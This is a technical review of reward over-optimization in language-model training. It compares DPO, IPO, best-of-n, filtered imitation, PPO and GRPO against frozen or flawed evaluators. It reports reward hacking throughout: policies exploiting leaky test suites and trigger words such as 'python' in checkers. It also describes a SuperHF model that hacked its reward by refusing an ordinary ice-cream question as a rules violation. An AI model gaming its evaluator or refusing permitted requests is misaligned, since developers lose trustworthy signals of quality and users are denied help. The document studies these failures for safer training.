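Developers often see the probability of both answers in a pair fall during DPO training. Rafailov and colleagues think this is natural when the reference policy has already learned to imitate the preferred answers. If the reference policy matches the distribution of those answers, their average log-probability is already as high as it can be, and any change to the policy lowers it. In the team's experiments, win rates first rose and then fell as the preferred answers became less likely, so some of the decline in likelihood accompanied real improvement.

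In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) question the assumption behind this explanation. They point out that the reference policy more often writes both answers in a pair, so its answers don't follow the distribution of the preferred ones. They suggest instead that the model may have learned something general. If the preferred summary in a pair has two mistakes and the rejected one has four, a model that has learned to count mistakes can raise the probability of a summary with none by lowering the probability of both stored summaries.

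Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial answers, each described by 16 numerical features that determined its reward. The 10,000 training pairs covered only 50 of the answers and left out the best one. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answers and correctly raised that of the best answer, as did online training with a reward model. The researchers then removed the shared features, so that learning about one answer gave no information about the others. In this version, with 500 answers, DPO still moved probability to answers outside the data, but regardless of their quality.

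Real language models fall between these two cases. They generalize well to answers that resemble the stored ones and less reliably to others, and a falling likelihood doesn't show whether a model is generalizing well. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) cautiously keeps a substantial penalty for moving away from the reference policy, partly to stop the likelihood of preferred answers from dropping.

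### The coverage theorem

Song and colleagues also compared the guarantees for offline and online training. Their analysis centers on the largest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all answers, which best-of-n caps at n. Global coverage means some constant C limits this ratio for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

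The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a true reward that can't be infinitely large.
- The reference policy wrote the stored answers.
- The learned reward has a small mean squared error, ε, on answers from the reference policy. For DPO this means its implicit reward, and for online training a separate reward model.
- In the online case, the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, and training finds the policy that maximizes the score minus β times the KL divergence.

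Under these assumptions, the trained policy's true reward minus its KL penalty is at most roughly C√ε below that of the best policy. C has to be the global constant for DPO, but online training can use the local one because the optimal policy stays within 2R′/β nats of the reference policy.

If global coverage fails, the offline guarantee disappears completely. In the proof, the reference policy produces only two of three possible answers. DPO's implicit reward is slightly too low on both, and the leftover probability goes to the third answer. Since the reference policy never produces that answer, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's overall score is minus infinity, even if the third answer is excellent. The proof shows that such a policy can meet the accuracy condition, but not that training would produce one. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO and expect it to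 hold for other contrastive losses, which compare a better answer with a worse one.

A language model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so global coverage technically holds. But C must be at least as large as the number of possible answers. For 50-token summaries with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that number is about 10²³⁵, which makes the guarantee worthless.

The online guarantee is better, but it can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose the reference policy writes an exploit one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 but is otherwise perfect. Then ε is one in a million and √ε is 0.001. With β at 0.1, the guarantee allows a KL divergence of 20 nats. A policy that writes only the exploit has a divergence of 13.8 nats, which is within that limit, so C is at least a million. The bound on the lost reward is then about 1,000, although a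 policy can lose at most 1. Song and colleagues say their theorem explains why online methods are less prone to reward hacking, but it does not protect against a rare exploit like this one.

The theorem combines two advantages of online training, a separate reward model and a KL penalty that uses the policy's own new answers. Song and colleagues tested the second on its own with a hybrid method, HyPO. It applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and penalizes the KL divergence measured on newly sampled answers, which it does not score. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8B Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. The KL penalty therefore helps even without scoring new answers, though PPO still had a higher win rate. The reward model may account for some of the remaining difference. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative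 Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that separately trained preference models classify newly generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does.

### Corrections that stay offline

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, tried to get the benefit of online samples without generating any. Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another, by giving more weight to the samples that the first distribution makes more likely. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the loss on each stored pair by

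[π(w)/π_ref(w)] · [π(l)/π_ref(l)],

with an upper limit so that a few pairs can't dominate. If both answers have become half as likely as they were, the pair counts for a quarter as much. If both have dropped to a tenth, it counts for a hundredth. Training therefore fades out as probability leaves the stored answers.

They tested the correction on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a "golden" reward model in place of human judges. With β at 0.01, most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. Corrected DPO kept its quality through two epochs and settled at about 30 nats from the reference policy. Another method, χPO, which penalizes leaving the reference policy more strongly, also avoided the decline. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the corrected model's answers over those in the dataset 74.0% of the time, compared with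 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

The correction restrains optimization, but no weight on a stored pair can show whether an answer outside the dataset is good. Its mathematical justification assumes that the reference policy generated the stored answers and that the trained and reference policies can produce the same set of answers. There don't seem to be any independent tests of the method from 2026.

Barla and colleagues point out that the first assumption often fails. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't obtain. They make this objection to χPO and to DPO with an added imitation loss, but it also applies to importance sampling.

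Their own method splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style model on each. It then bases each answer's probability on the lowest that any of these models assigns, after rescaling. An answer that becomes likely by accident in one model should rarely become likely in all of them. The method consistently beat DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but it can't correct a mistake shared by every model it trains on the subsets.

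### Repeated passes and wrong labels

The early peak that Rafailov and colleagues found came before the model had seen any pair twice, so ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples over repeated passes, can't explain it. Extra passes can still make the drift worse. When Song and colleagues ran five epochs of DPO, the policy moved further from its reference on held-out prompts than it did with HyPO.

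Wrong labels would mislead a model even if the dataset covered every possible answer. This problem is separate from probability flowing to unscored answers, which can happen even if every label is correct. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied wrong labels by having small models supervise larger ones. A small model wrote the example answers for the larger model to imitate, and a classifier of the same small size chose between pairs of answers. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD), and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones (SaferPaca). The largest model had 70 billion parameters.

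Imitation worked fairly well. On all three tasks, the larger model did better than the small model whose answers it copied, though worse than if it had trained on correct answers. Further training with DPO on the unreliable comparisons helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the model worse. The model over-optimized when the penalty was weak and barely changed when it was strong. When Ye and colleagues replaced the classifier with a judge given the correct answers, DPO worked well on GSM8K, and weak penalties gave the best results.

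Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to edit the examples. It splits the examples in half, trains a model on each half, and has each model write new answers for the other half. The unreliable judge compares the new answers with the old ones, and up to 15% of the examples change in each round. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the edited set by imitation. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K when a 2B model supervised a 7B model.

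| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The refined models also moved much further from the starting model than the DPO models did, so a large KL divergence wasn't harmful in itself. The judge still mattered, because swapping in new answers without any comparisons made the models worse.

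In a smaller study, paid workers had one or two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions and up to a minute for each comparison. Label refinement improved the model over both rounds. DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly and then leveled off.

This isn't a clean comparison of offline and online training, because both DPO and label refinement involved generating new answers. DPO got its answers from the latest model in each round. The methods differed in how they used the comparisons and in whether training restarted from the original model. DPO also depended on careful selection of the labels. After one round on GSM8K, it reached 36% accuracy with the 15% of comparisons that the judge was most confident about, but only 32% with all of them.

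### What applies to filtered imitation

Unlike DPO's loss, the filtered imitation loss depends on the absolute probability of each kept answer. Policy A, which writes the passing program 30% of the time, therefore has a much lower loss than policy B, which writes it 1% of the time. On a prompt in the dataset, the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the kept answers, in the proportions in which they appear. The average likelihood of those answers should rise during training, and if it falls, the training is going wrong.

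The negative half of the coverage theorem doesn't apply either, because it concerns contrastive losses. The best-of-n cap, which assumes perfect copying, holds regardless of what the reference policy covers.

The hump-shaped curves also don't apply directly to filtered imitation, which Rafailov and colleagues didn't test. Adding an imitation loss to DPO doesn't make it as safe as filtered imitation. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with that combination, which still over-optimized at β = 0.01.

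Repeated passes and wrong labels affect filtered imitation as much as any other method. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that imitation tolerates a fair number of mistakes, but they used small models that were not exploiting a test.

Like DPO, GRPO makes other answers more likely when it makes failing answers less likely. But GRPO keeps sampling from the model, so any answers that become common will receive a score, though only from the same frozen evaluator.

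## Against the same frozen reward, which method goes wrong first?

The answer depends on whether the methods are compared at the same KL divergence or the same proxy reward. At the same KL divergence, offline preference training does worse than the online version of the same method. Best-of-n passes its peak at a much smaller KL divergence than PPO, but the two look fairly similar at the same proxy reward. Developers of coding models would probably most want to see expert iteration compared with GRPO or PPO on one task with an exploitable test, but a search for such an experiment from 2025 or 2026 found none.

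### PPO against best-of-n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each frozen proxy using PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, best-of-n, which stands in for one round of filtered imitation with perfect copying.

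Counting from zero at the start, the average gold reward followed these formulas, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- PPO: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b take different values for the two methods. The term with a describes the gain from optimization, and the term with b describes how much over-optimization reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues link the two terms to different faults in the proxy. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of any gain on the proxy is a gain in true reward. This kind of noise lowers a, but it never makes the true reward fall. A fall requires a more systematic error in the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute this error mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and they found that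 b shrinks as the proxy gets larger.

Under the same formulas, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. PPO's curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Relative to the KL divergence at the peak, a developer can therefore overshoot further with PPO before the gain is gone.

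Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Results for individual prompts are much less regular than the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a confused answer about a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. By n = 30,000, the choice was an answer about potholes, with a gold score slightly higher than the sponge's.

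PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimize. Best-of-n's KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. But the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, then reached a higher peak gold reward.

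Adding a KL penalty to PPO gave no more gold reward at a given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. The gold reward of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of the smaller one. This is only limited reassurance, because Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they expected that their formulas might fail for models that could.

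### A ceiling that applies to every method

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results, but they found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They assume that the true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy that has learned from M comparisons and moved K nats from a starting policy that ignores reward can then gain at most

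s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit exists because moving probability onto better answers increases KL divergence. The second comes from the labels, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. No policy can therefore do better than picking the best relevant answer among those 2M. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimization can't raise this limit and may well do harm.

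This model helps explain why best-of-n gains so much per nat of KL divergence. With a perfect evaluator, best-of-16 gains about 1.77 standard deviations for 1.83 nats, close to the ceiling of 1.91. PPO's extra KL divergence must therefore go mostly into changes that don't earn reward. With p = 1, increasing the number of labeled comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%.

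Aouad and colleagues checked the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the best gold reward over all values of n followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992. A plain logarithm fit nearly as well, at 0.990, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. They also got similar results by reweighting sampled answers to imitate ideal training with a KL penalty, but trained no policies. In their model, the ceiling holds for both PPO and filtered imitation, so it can't show which goes wrong first.

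### The same loss with stored or fresh answers

PPO and best-of-n differ in almost every respect, whereas Tang and colleagues isolated the source of the answers by using the same IPO loss for online and offline training. They ran both on four datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots. A preference model with 11 billion parameters was the gold judge and relabelled all the pairs. The policies and the proxy judge that scored the online runs each had 770 million parameters. They measured quality by how often the gold judge preferred a policy's answers to those of a strong fixed baseline.

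Both kinds of training over-optimized, with win rates that rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally had the better win rate at equal KL divergence. Its advantage was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tang and colleagues pooled the offline results over several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, but used one fixed recipe for the online runs. This gave offline training more chances to reach a high win rate, although earlier work had already tuned the online recipe extensively on the summarization data.

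One possible explanation is that online training sees better or more varied answers. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving all 128,000 scored pairs from an online run (4,000 steps of 32 pairs). Training a fresh copy of the starting model on those pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. They instead shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline, so the model saw the same answers with the same scores, but at different points in training.

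Shuffling removed most of the benefit on three datasets, where the shuffled data did little better than the ordinary offline data even after tuning. The contents of the data therefore can't explain the whole gap, and neither can the coverage theorem, which concerns the answers a dataset can include. An early update on shuffled data may compare two answers from a late policy that the current policy would almost never write. The exception was Chat Arena, where the shuffled data came much closer to online training.

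Better answers didn't close the gap either. When the final online policy wrote both answers in every pair and the gold judge labelled them, offline training barely improved on the starting model. These answers were much better than anything the starting model could write, and the labels were better than those in the online runs. Offline training worked better when the starting model wrote at least one answer in each pair.

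The offline runs did learn the task their loss trained them for. When used as classifiers, offline policies picked the preferred answer in 60–70% of the stored pairs. Online policies did no better than chance at this but wrote better answers. The gap in answer quality persisted in policies with up to 11 billion parameters, though it narrowed slowly with size.

Tang and colleagues also tested filtered imitation, replacing IPO with a loss that trains the model to copy the better answer in each pair. Copying fresh answers still beat copying the original stored ones on most datasets, although stored data did as well or slightly better on Chat Arena. Unlike with IPO, the shuffled online data nearly matched online training, so the contents of the data seem to matter much more than their timing for filtered imitation. A developer who archives an online run and later trains a model to copy its best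 answers can expect to recover most of the improvement, and presumably most of any exploits that scored well.

### Is KL divergence a fair yardstick?

Tang and colleagues use KL divergence to measure how much each method has optimized, which they say allows a calibrated comparison. Gao and colleagues had earlier recommended KL divergence for comparing runs of one method but advised against using it to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL divergence without affecting either score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter the policy's behavior a lot while adding little KL divergence.

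The warning applies to Tang and colleagues' experiment even though the online and offline methods used the same loss. Offline IPO can move probability to answers that nobody scored, and all of that movement counts towards its KL divergence. Counting it makes sense if the aim is to keep the model close to its original behavior, but is misleading if the aim is to measure how strongly each method has optimized the frozen reward.

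But the height of a peak doesn't depend on the horizontal axis. Online IPO's best policy beats offline IPO's best policy whether the axis shows nats, hours or dollars, and PPO's higher peak of gold reward doesn't depend on the axis either. The choice of axis does affect the order in which methods peak, and any comparison between two policies before or after their peaks.

Ranking the methods by evaluator queries gives strange results. Best-of-60,000 needs 60,000 scores for every answer. PPO queries the evaluator during training and then answers any number of prompts without it, so in a product with many users it presumably gets much more optimization out of each query. Offline IPO makes no new queries during its updates, so it goes wrong "first" by default, which is very little evidence about its safety.

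Comparing methods by training steps has a similar problem, because best-of-n can over-optimize without any updates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closest to a fair comparison. It plots summary quality against the number of training samples for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO and a reweighted variant called WPO got worse with longer training, so the researchers stopped them at 100,000 samples. PPO levelled off on the same task.

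| Yardstick | PPO and best-of-n | Online and offline preference training |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Best-of-n peaks first | Online usually better at equal KL |
| Proxy reward | Roughly similar, with a higher peak for PPO | No comparison reported |
| Evaluator queries | PPO probably peaks first if it serves many prompts | Offline first, because it makes no new queries |
| Training steps or samples | Best-of-n first, because it makes no updates | DPO declines while PPO levels off |

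Proxy reward is probably the best of the four for a frozen evaluator, since developers watch it and try to raise it. True reward would be better still. Greenblatt's argument about usefulness suggests comparing how often two policies cheat when they are equally good at the real task. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues made this comparison, and an average gold score could easily miss a rare exploit.

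### Iterated imitation against PPO

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain et al., 2023) compares PPO directly with a form of expert iteration. For each prompt, the method samples 16 answers, keeps the one that a frozen reward model scores highest, and makes one update to train the policy on it. A penalty keeps the policy close to the original model. The default run uses 2,048 prompts, one per round, and so scores 32,768 answers. It is almost fully online because the policy is updated after every prompt. The policy starts as LLaMA-7B, either raw or instruction-tuned.

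Iterated imitation matched or beat PPO on reward and was much easier to train. Across 100 runs with different settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward, compared with 85% of the iterated imitation runs. Once Mukobi and colleagues had found good settings, both methods were about equally stable over 20 random seeds. Iterated imitation took about six times as long per run, though the researchers had spent months and hundreds of runs getting PPO to work.

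Easier training didn't prevent reward hacking. Without the penalty, iterated imitation reached its highest rewards, but the resulting models gave nearly the same answer to everything. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, one such model replied that the question violated its community standards, then repeated itself. It gave this reply or a close variant to almost every hostile test question, where a refusal presumably scored well. With a substantial penalty, the reward was slightly lower, and the answers stayed about as varied as the original model's.

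PPO without a penalty instead ended with a reward of −2.86, compared with −1.85 at the best penalty, because training became unstable. In these experiments, the imitation method clearly exploited the reward model when unconstrained, while PPO had trouble raising the score. The convenience of stable training therefore comes with a risk, because it also makes an exploit easier to reach.

The study can't show which method's true quality peaks first, because its test scores came from a second reward model trained on the other half of the same preference data. The two reward models' scores agreed closely, so the second would probably miss the same exploits. GPT-4 provided a more independent check. It gave the highest overall rating to iterated imitation from the instruction-tuned start, and low ratings to both PPO models and to iterated imitation from raw LLaMA. Mukobi and colleagues read the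 low ratings as a possible sign of over-optimization. In direct comparisons, however, GPT-4 preferred the instruction-tuned PPO model to its imitation counterpart 55% of the time. The 640 comparisons covered 28 pairs of models, or about 23 per pair, so a 55–45 split is almost no evidence that either model is better.

Mukobi and colleagues also varied the number of rounds. At one extreme the policy trained after every prompt, and at the other it answered all the prompts before training on the selected answers in a single pass. The proxy reward tended to be lower with fewer rounds. This fits the idea that one round of selection applies limited pressure, but without a gold reward we can't tell whether the single-pass policy was safer or just less well trained.

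### Rankings that change with the model

Other experiments found a different order. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO over-optimized severely and did worse than both DPO and RPO, a version of DPO with an added imitation loss. The paper attributes DPO's decline to overfitting to the dataset rather than reward over-optimization, because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. That distinction is reasonable, but both problems give users bad answers. The reversal may partly reflect how hard PPO is to tune. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of where the answers come from, because PPO and DPO differ in many other ways.

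Online methods also differ a lot from one another, and their ranking can change with the model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compared GRPO with A2C, an older policy-gradient method. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, A2C hacked the reward between about 15,000 and 17,000 steps, when its proxy reward rose from 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell. GRPO stayed mostly stable. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO showed sustained hacking and A2C showed no clear sign of it. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, neither method hacked for long.

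*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more consistent winner, GRPO. It trained models with 2 and 8 billion parameters on a deliberately hackable reward, using GRPO and two related methods. These were RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every answer gets the same reward. GRPO resisted hacking best at the smaller size and tied with DAPO for best at the larger one, while RLOO did badly at both. The paper recommends GRPO when the reward is unreliable.

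But at the smaller size, GRPO also raised the proxy reward most slowly. The paper's explanation is that GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards, which slows both learning and exploitation. Comparing methods after the same number of steps favors the one whose proxy reward has risen least. Some of GRPO's advantage might disappear at equal proxy reward, and a developer who keeps training until the proxy reward looks good would lose that part.

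### When the test can be cheated

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) discusses an idealized analysis showing that GRPO raises the pass rate on a test above the reference policy's. The proof holds for any pass/fail reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the test accepts, including wrong answers.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how quickly GRPO can go wrong against a flawed checker. Over 20 rounds of training, each with two prompts and eight answers per prompt (320 answers in total), the share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds showed the same pattern. A second starting model, prepared with a different mix of examples, ended with 0.5% correct.

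In theory, filtered imitation should do much better here. At the start, about 44% of the accepted answers were correct. Perfect copying preserves the mix of accepted answers, so one round would raise the share of correct answers from 30.5% to roughly 44% if the prompts are similar, and more rounds would leave it there. But idealized online training also preserves that mix, and real GRPO clearly didn't. The network must have learned the exploit more readily than the correct solutions. It might do the same under filtered imitation, but the experiment that would settle this seems to be missing.

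There is even a reason to expect expert iteration to be worse on some prompts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that filtered imitation with fresh samples for every update maximizes the logarithm of the pass rate, given enough samples, whereas the plain policy gradient maximizes the pass rate itself. Both objectives are highest when every answer passes, but they weight prompts differently. The table shows how strongly each method pushes on a prompt's pass rate with eight sampled answers, relative to the plain policy gradient and ignoring clipping and KL penalties.

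| Pass rate on the prompt | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Filtered imitation with fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1 | 2.6 | 7.7 |

Filtered imitation gives the prompt with a 1% pass rate almost four times as much weight as the one with a 50% pass rate, while GRPO gives it only 1.4 times as much. The extra weight is useful if the rare passing answer is a correct solution to a hard problem, but it also pushes the model strongly towards exploits on prompts it can't solve honestly. The effect depends on averaging over the kept answers to each prompt. If developers instead pool all the passing answers and weight them equally, the method matches the plain policy gradient.

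Chaudhry's comparison of GRPO and filtered imitation, which uses the same checker for both, is the closest to the missing experiment. Filtered imitation was tuned with a sweep of 27 runs, while GRPO used a single recipe, so poor tuning of filtered imitation shouldn't explain a win for GRPO. But the comparison tests whether filtering can match GRPO's performance, using a checker that compares each final answer with a known correct one, so it doesn't show which method exploits a flawed checker first. Testing that would take fairly little work: the runs could be repeated with a known flaw in the checker, counting each method's exploits whenever the two reach the same pass rate.

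## What happens when the evaluator or the data goes out of date?

An evaluator or a dataset can go out of date without changing, because the policy changes during training. In online training, the policy generates new answers as it changes, but the evaluator can become less accurate on them. In offline training, the scores stay as accurate as they were when the evaluator assigned them, but they apply to answers that the policy may no longer write.

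Fixing a stale evaluator requires new information about quality, such as human comparisons or extra tests, while fixing stale data only requires new samples from the policy.

### A reward model that loses accuracy during a run

Tang and colleagues measured how an unchanged evaluator goes out of date during an online run. They sampled 64 answer pairs from the run near each of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and checked how often the proxy preference model agreed with the gold judge about which answer was better. The proxy was right about 70–90% of the time on its own training data, depending on the task, but its accuracy fell as the policy drifted away from that data. They think this partly explains why their online runs over-optimized.

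The direction of the change is clearer than its size, because each curve comes from a single run and, with 64 pairs, chance can easily move an accuracy of 75% by 5 points. Accuracy may have fallen because the proxy is worse at judging unfamiliar answers, or because the pairs became harder to judge, since a policy that has settled into one style tends to write two similar answers. The training signal gets worse in both cases.

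Even so, the proxy was generally much more accurate on this stream than the offline policy's implicit reward, which came from the same stored pairs. So although offline training never scores unfamiliar answers, it doesn't avoid the problem of judging them.

Some evaluator faults are not caused by drift. The proxy read two answers in order, and after training it still slightly preferred one position. Tang and colleagues found that online training could easily exploit this bias, so they scored every pair in both orders and compared the results. The correction was simple, but they had to know about the bias to make it.

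### Four rounds of new labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested what happens when developers keep correcting the reward model during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). At the start of each of four rounds, the latest 410-million-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. A new proxy reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these choices, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. The experiment used eight random seeds for almost every setting.

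Developers who work this way have to make three decisions between rounds, and the study compared several options for each.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to train the reward model on | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Which reward model to optimize | Newest, the mean or minimum of all of them, or one with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
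| Where the policy starts | The original model, the previous round's policy, or a point in between | The original model was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, an extreme distance that the policy could reach because the KL penalty was tiny. By the fourth round, all three ways of choosing labels kept the gold reward positive even at high KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimization remained regardless of the design choices.

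Part of this improvement came from the labels being newer, not just more numerous. A reward model trained only on the newest labels had 1,000 comparisons in round four, the same number as in round one, and still prevented the collapse. The result of training on all the labels collected so far is harder to interpret, because by round four that model used four times as many comparisons.

The corrected reward models also began going out of date immediately. The researchers compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, which can reveal errors that don't show up in an average. The mismatch was small while the policy's answers resembled the most recently labelled ones, but it grew again at high KL divergence in every round, most quickly in the first.

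Correcting the reward model often didn't repair the policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimized again in round two, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four. The study attributes this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform for it to find better ones. Starting each round from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights gave better results, which improved steadily, but the worst runs never recovered.

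Restarting from the original model avoids this damage but discards what the policy had learned. A developer who plans to correct the evaluator should therefore keep copies of the policy from before it went wrong. The models here were tiny, and the advice about combining reward models already changed with size. With 160-million-parameter proxies, taking the mean or minimum of all the reward models worked nearly as well as keeping all the labels.

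More rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to produce a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on the answers of a policy trained against it. In theory, repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO generally doesn't meet this condition, because a slightly different reward can have a very different best policy.

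### Corrections need outside information

Expert iteration makes it convenient to correct an evaluator between rounds, because the policy isn't changing then and all the new answers come from one known version of it. People can label some of the answers, and developers can retrain the reward model and rescore the whole batch before using it to update the policy.

Online training can pause for the same purpose. The iterated RLHF study did this, using PPO for the training within each round. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also retrains its reward model on the policy's latest answers. The main difference is that a method with rounds has to stop anyway, whereas somebody has to decide to stop an online run, possibly while its proxy reward is still rising.

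Batching the data helps only if someone uses the pauses between batches to make the correction. In the earlier example, five rounds of best-of-16 against a frozen evaluator raised an exploit from one in a million answers to 65% of them, and nobody made a correction in any of the four pauses between rounds.

An evaluator that keeps changing can also fail. Some methods use no reference answers and reward the most common answer among the policy's own samples, so the evaluator changes at every step. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey from October 2026, reports one such run in which the reward's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 48% over about 260 steps while the policy's reward kept rising. Another method rewards the policy's confidence in its own answers. The policy exploited a frozen confidence scorer near step 100. A scorer that changed with the policy lasted through 150 steps, but longer runs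 in other studies collapsed.

These evaluators were up to date with the policy but had no new information about what is correct. In one of the surveyed experiments, real labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### Checkers with permanent holes

A test suite gives the same program the same result at update 1 and at update 4,000. But it also passes some wrong programs, and it will keep passing them until someone adds a test they fail.

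An evaluator can miss many errors. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) checked programs written by two Qwen3 models against the public tests of three coding benchmarks. Every program that failed was wrong, because the tests check things any correct program must do. But among the programs that passed, about 20% were wrong on CodeContests, 25% on LiveCodeBench and 65% on TACO.

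Their remedy is to train only on the failures. The method lowers the probability of failing programs and treats passing ones as unlabelled, so it never directly rewards a hard-coded program. After this training, the smaller model solved an average of 52.9% of problems across five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. But lowering the probability of failing programs raises the probability of others, which may include programs that cheat. The score counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is right, so the other 15 could be exploits without lowering it.

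The size of a hole turns out to be a poor guide to the damage it does. *Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies and concludes that whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Take random errors first. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, regardless of what they contain, the useful signal shrinks by a factor of

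J = 1 − a − b.

Flipping 40% of the rewards leaves J at 0.2, a fifth of the signal. Yet when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, their Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Random errors mostly slow the policy down, because it can't learn to trigger them. However, a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

Errors with a trigger are far worse. Egashira and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The damage depended on the extra reward the trigger earned multiplied by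 how often the model used it before training. That fits the earlier argument that exploits missing from the starting policy's answers take much longer to spread.

Real test suites can be leaky without being exploitable. In an experiment by Zhang, the leaky original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps. A developer who only counted errors would probably worry more about these tests than about the word "python".

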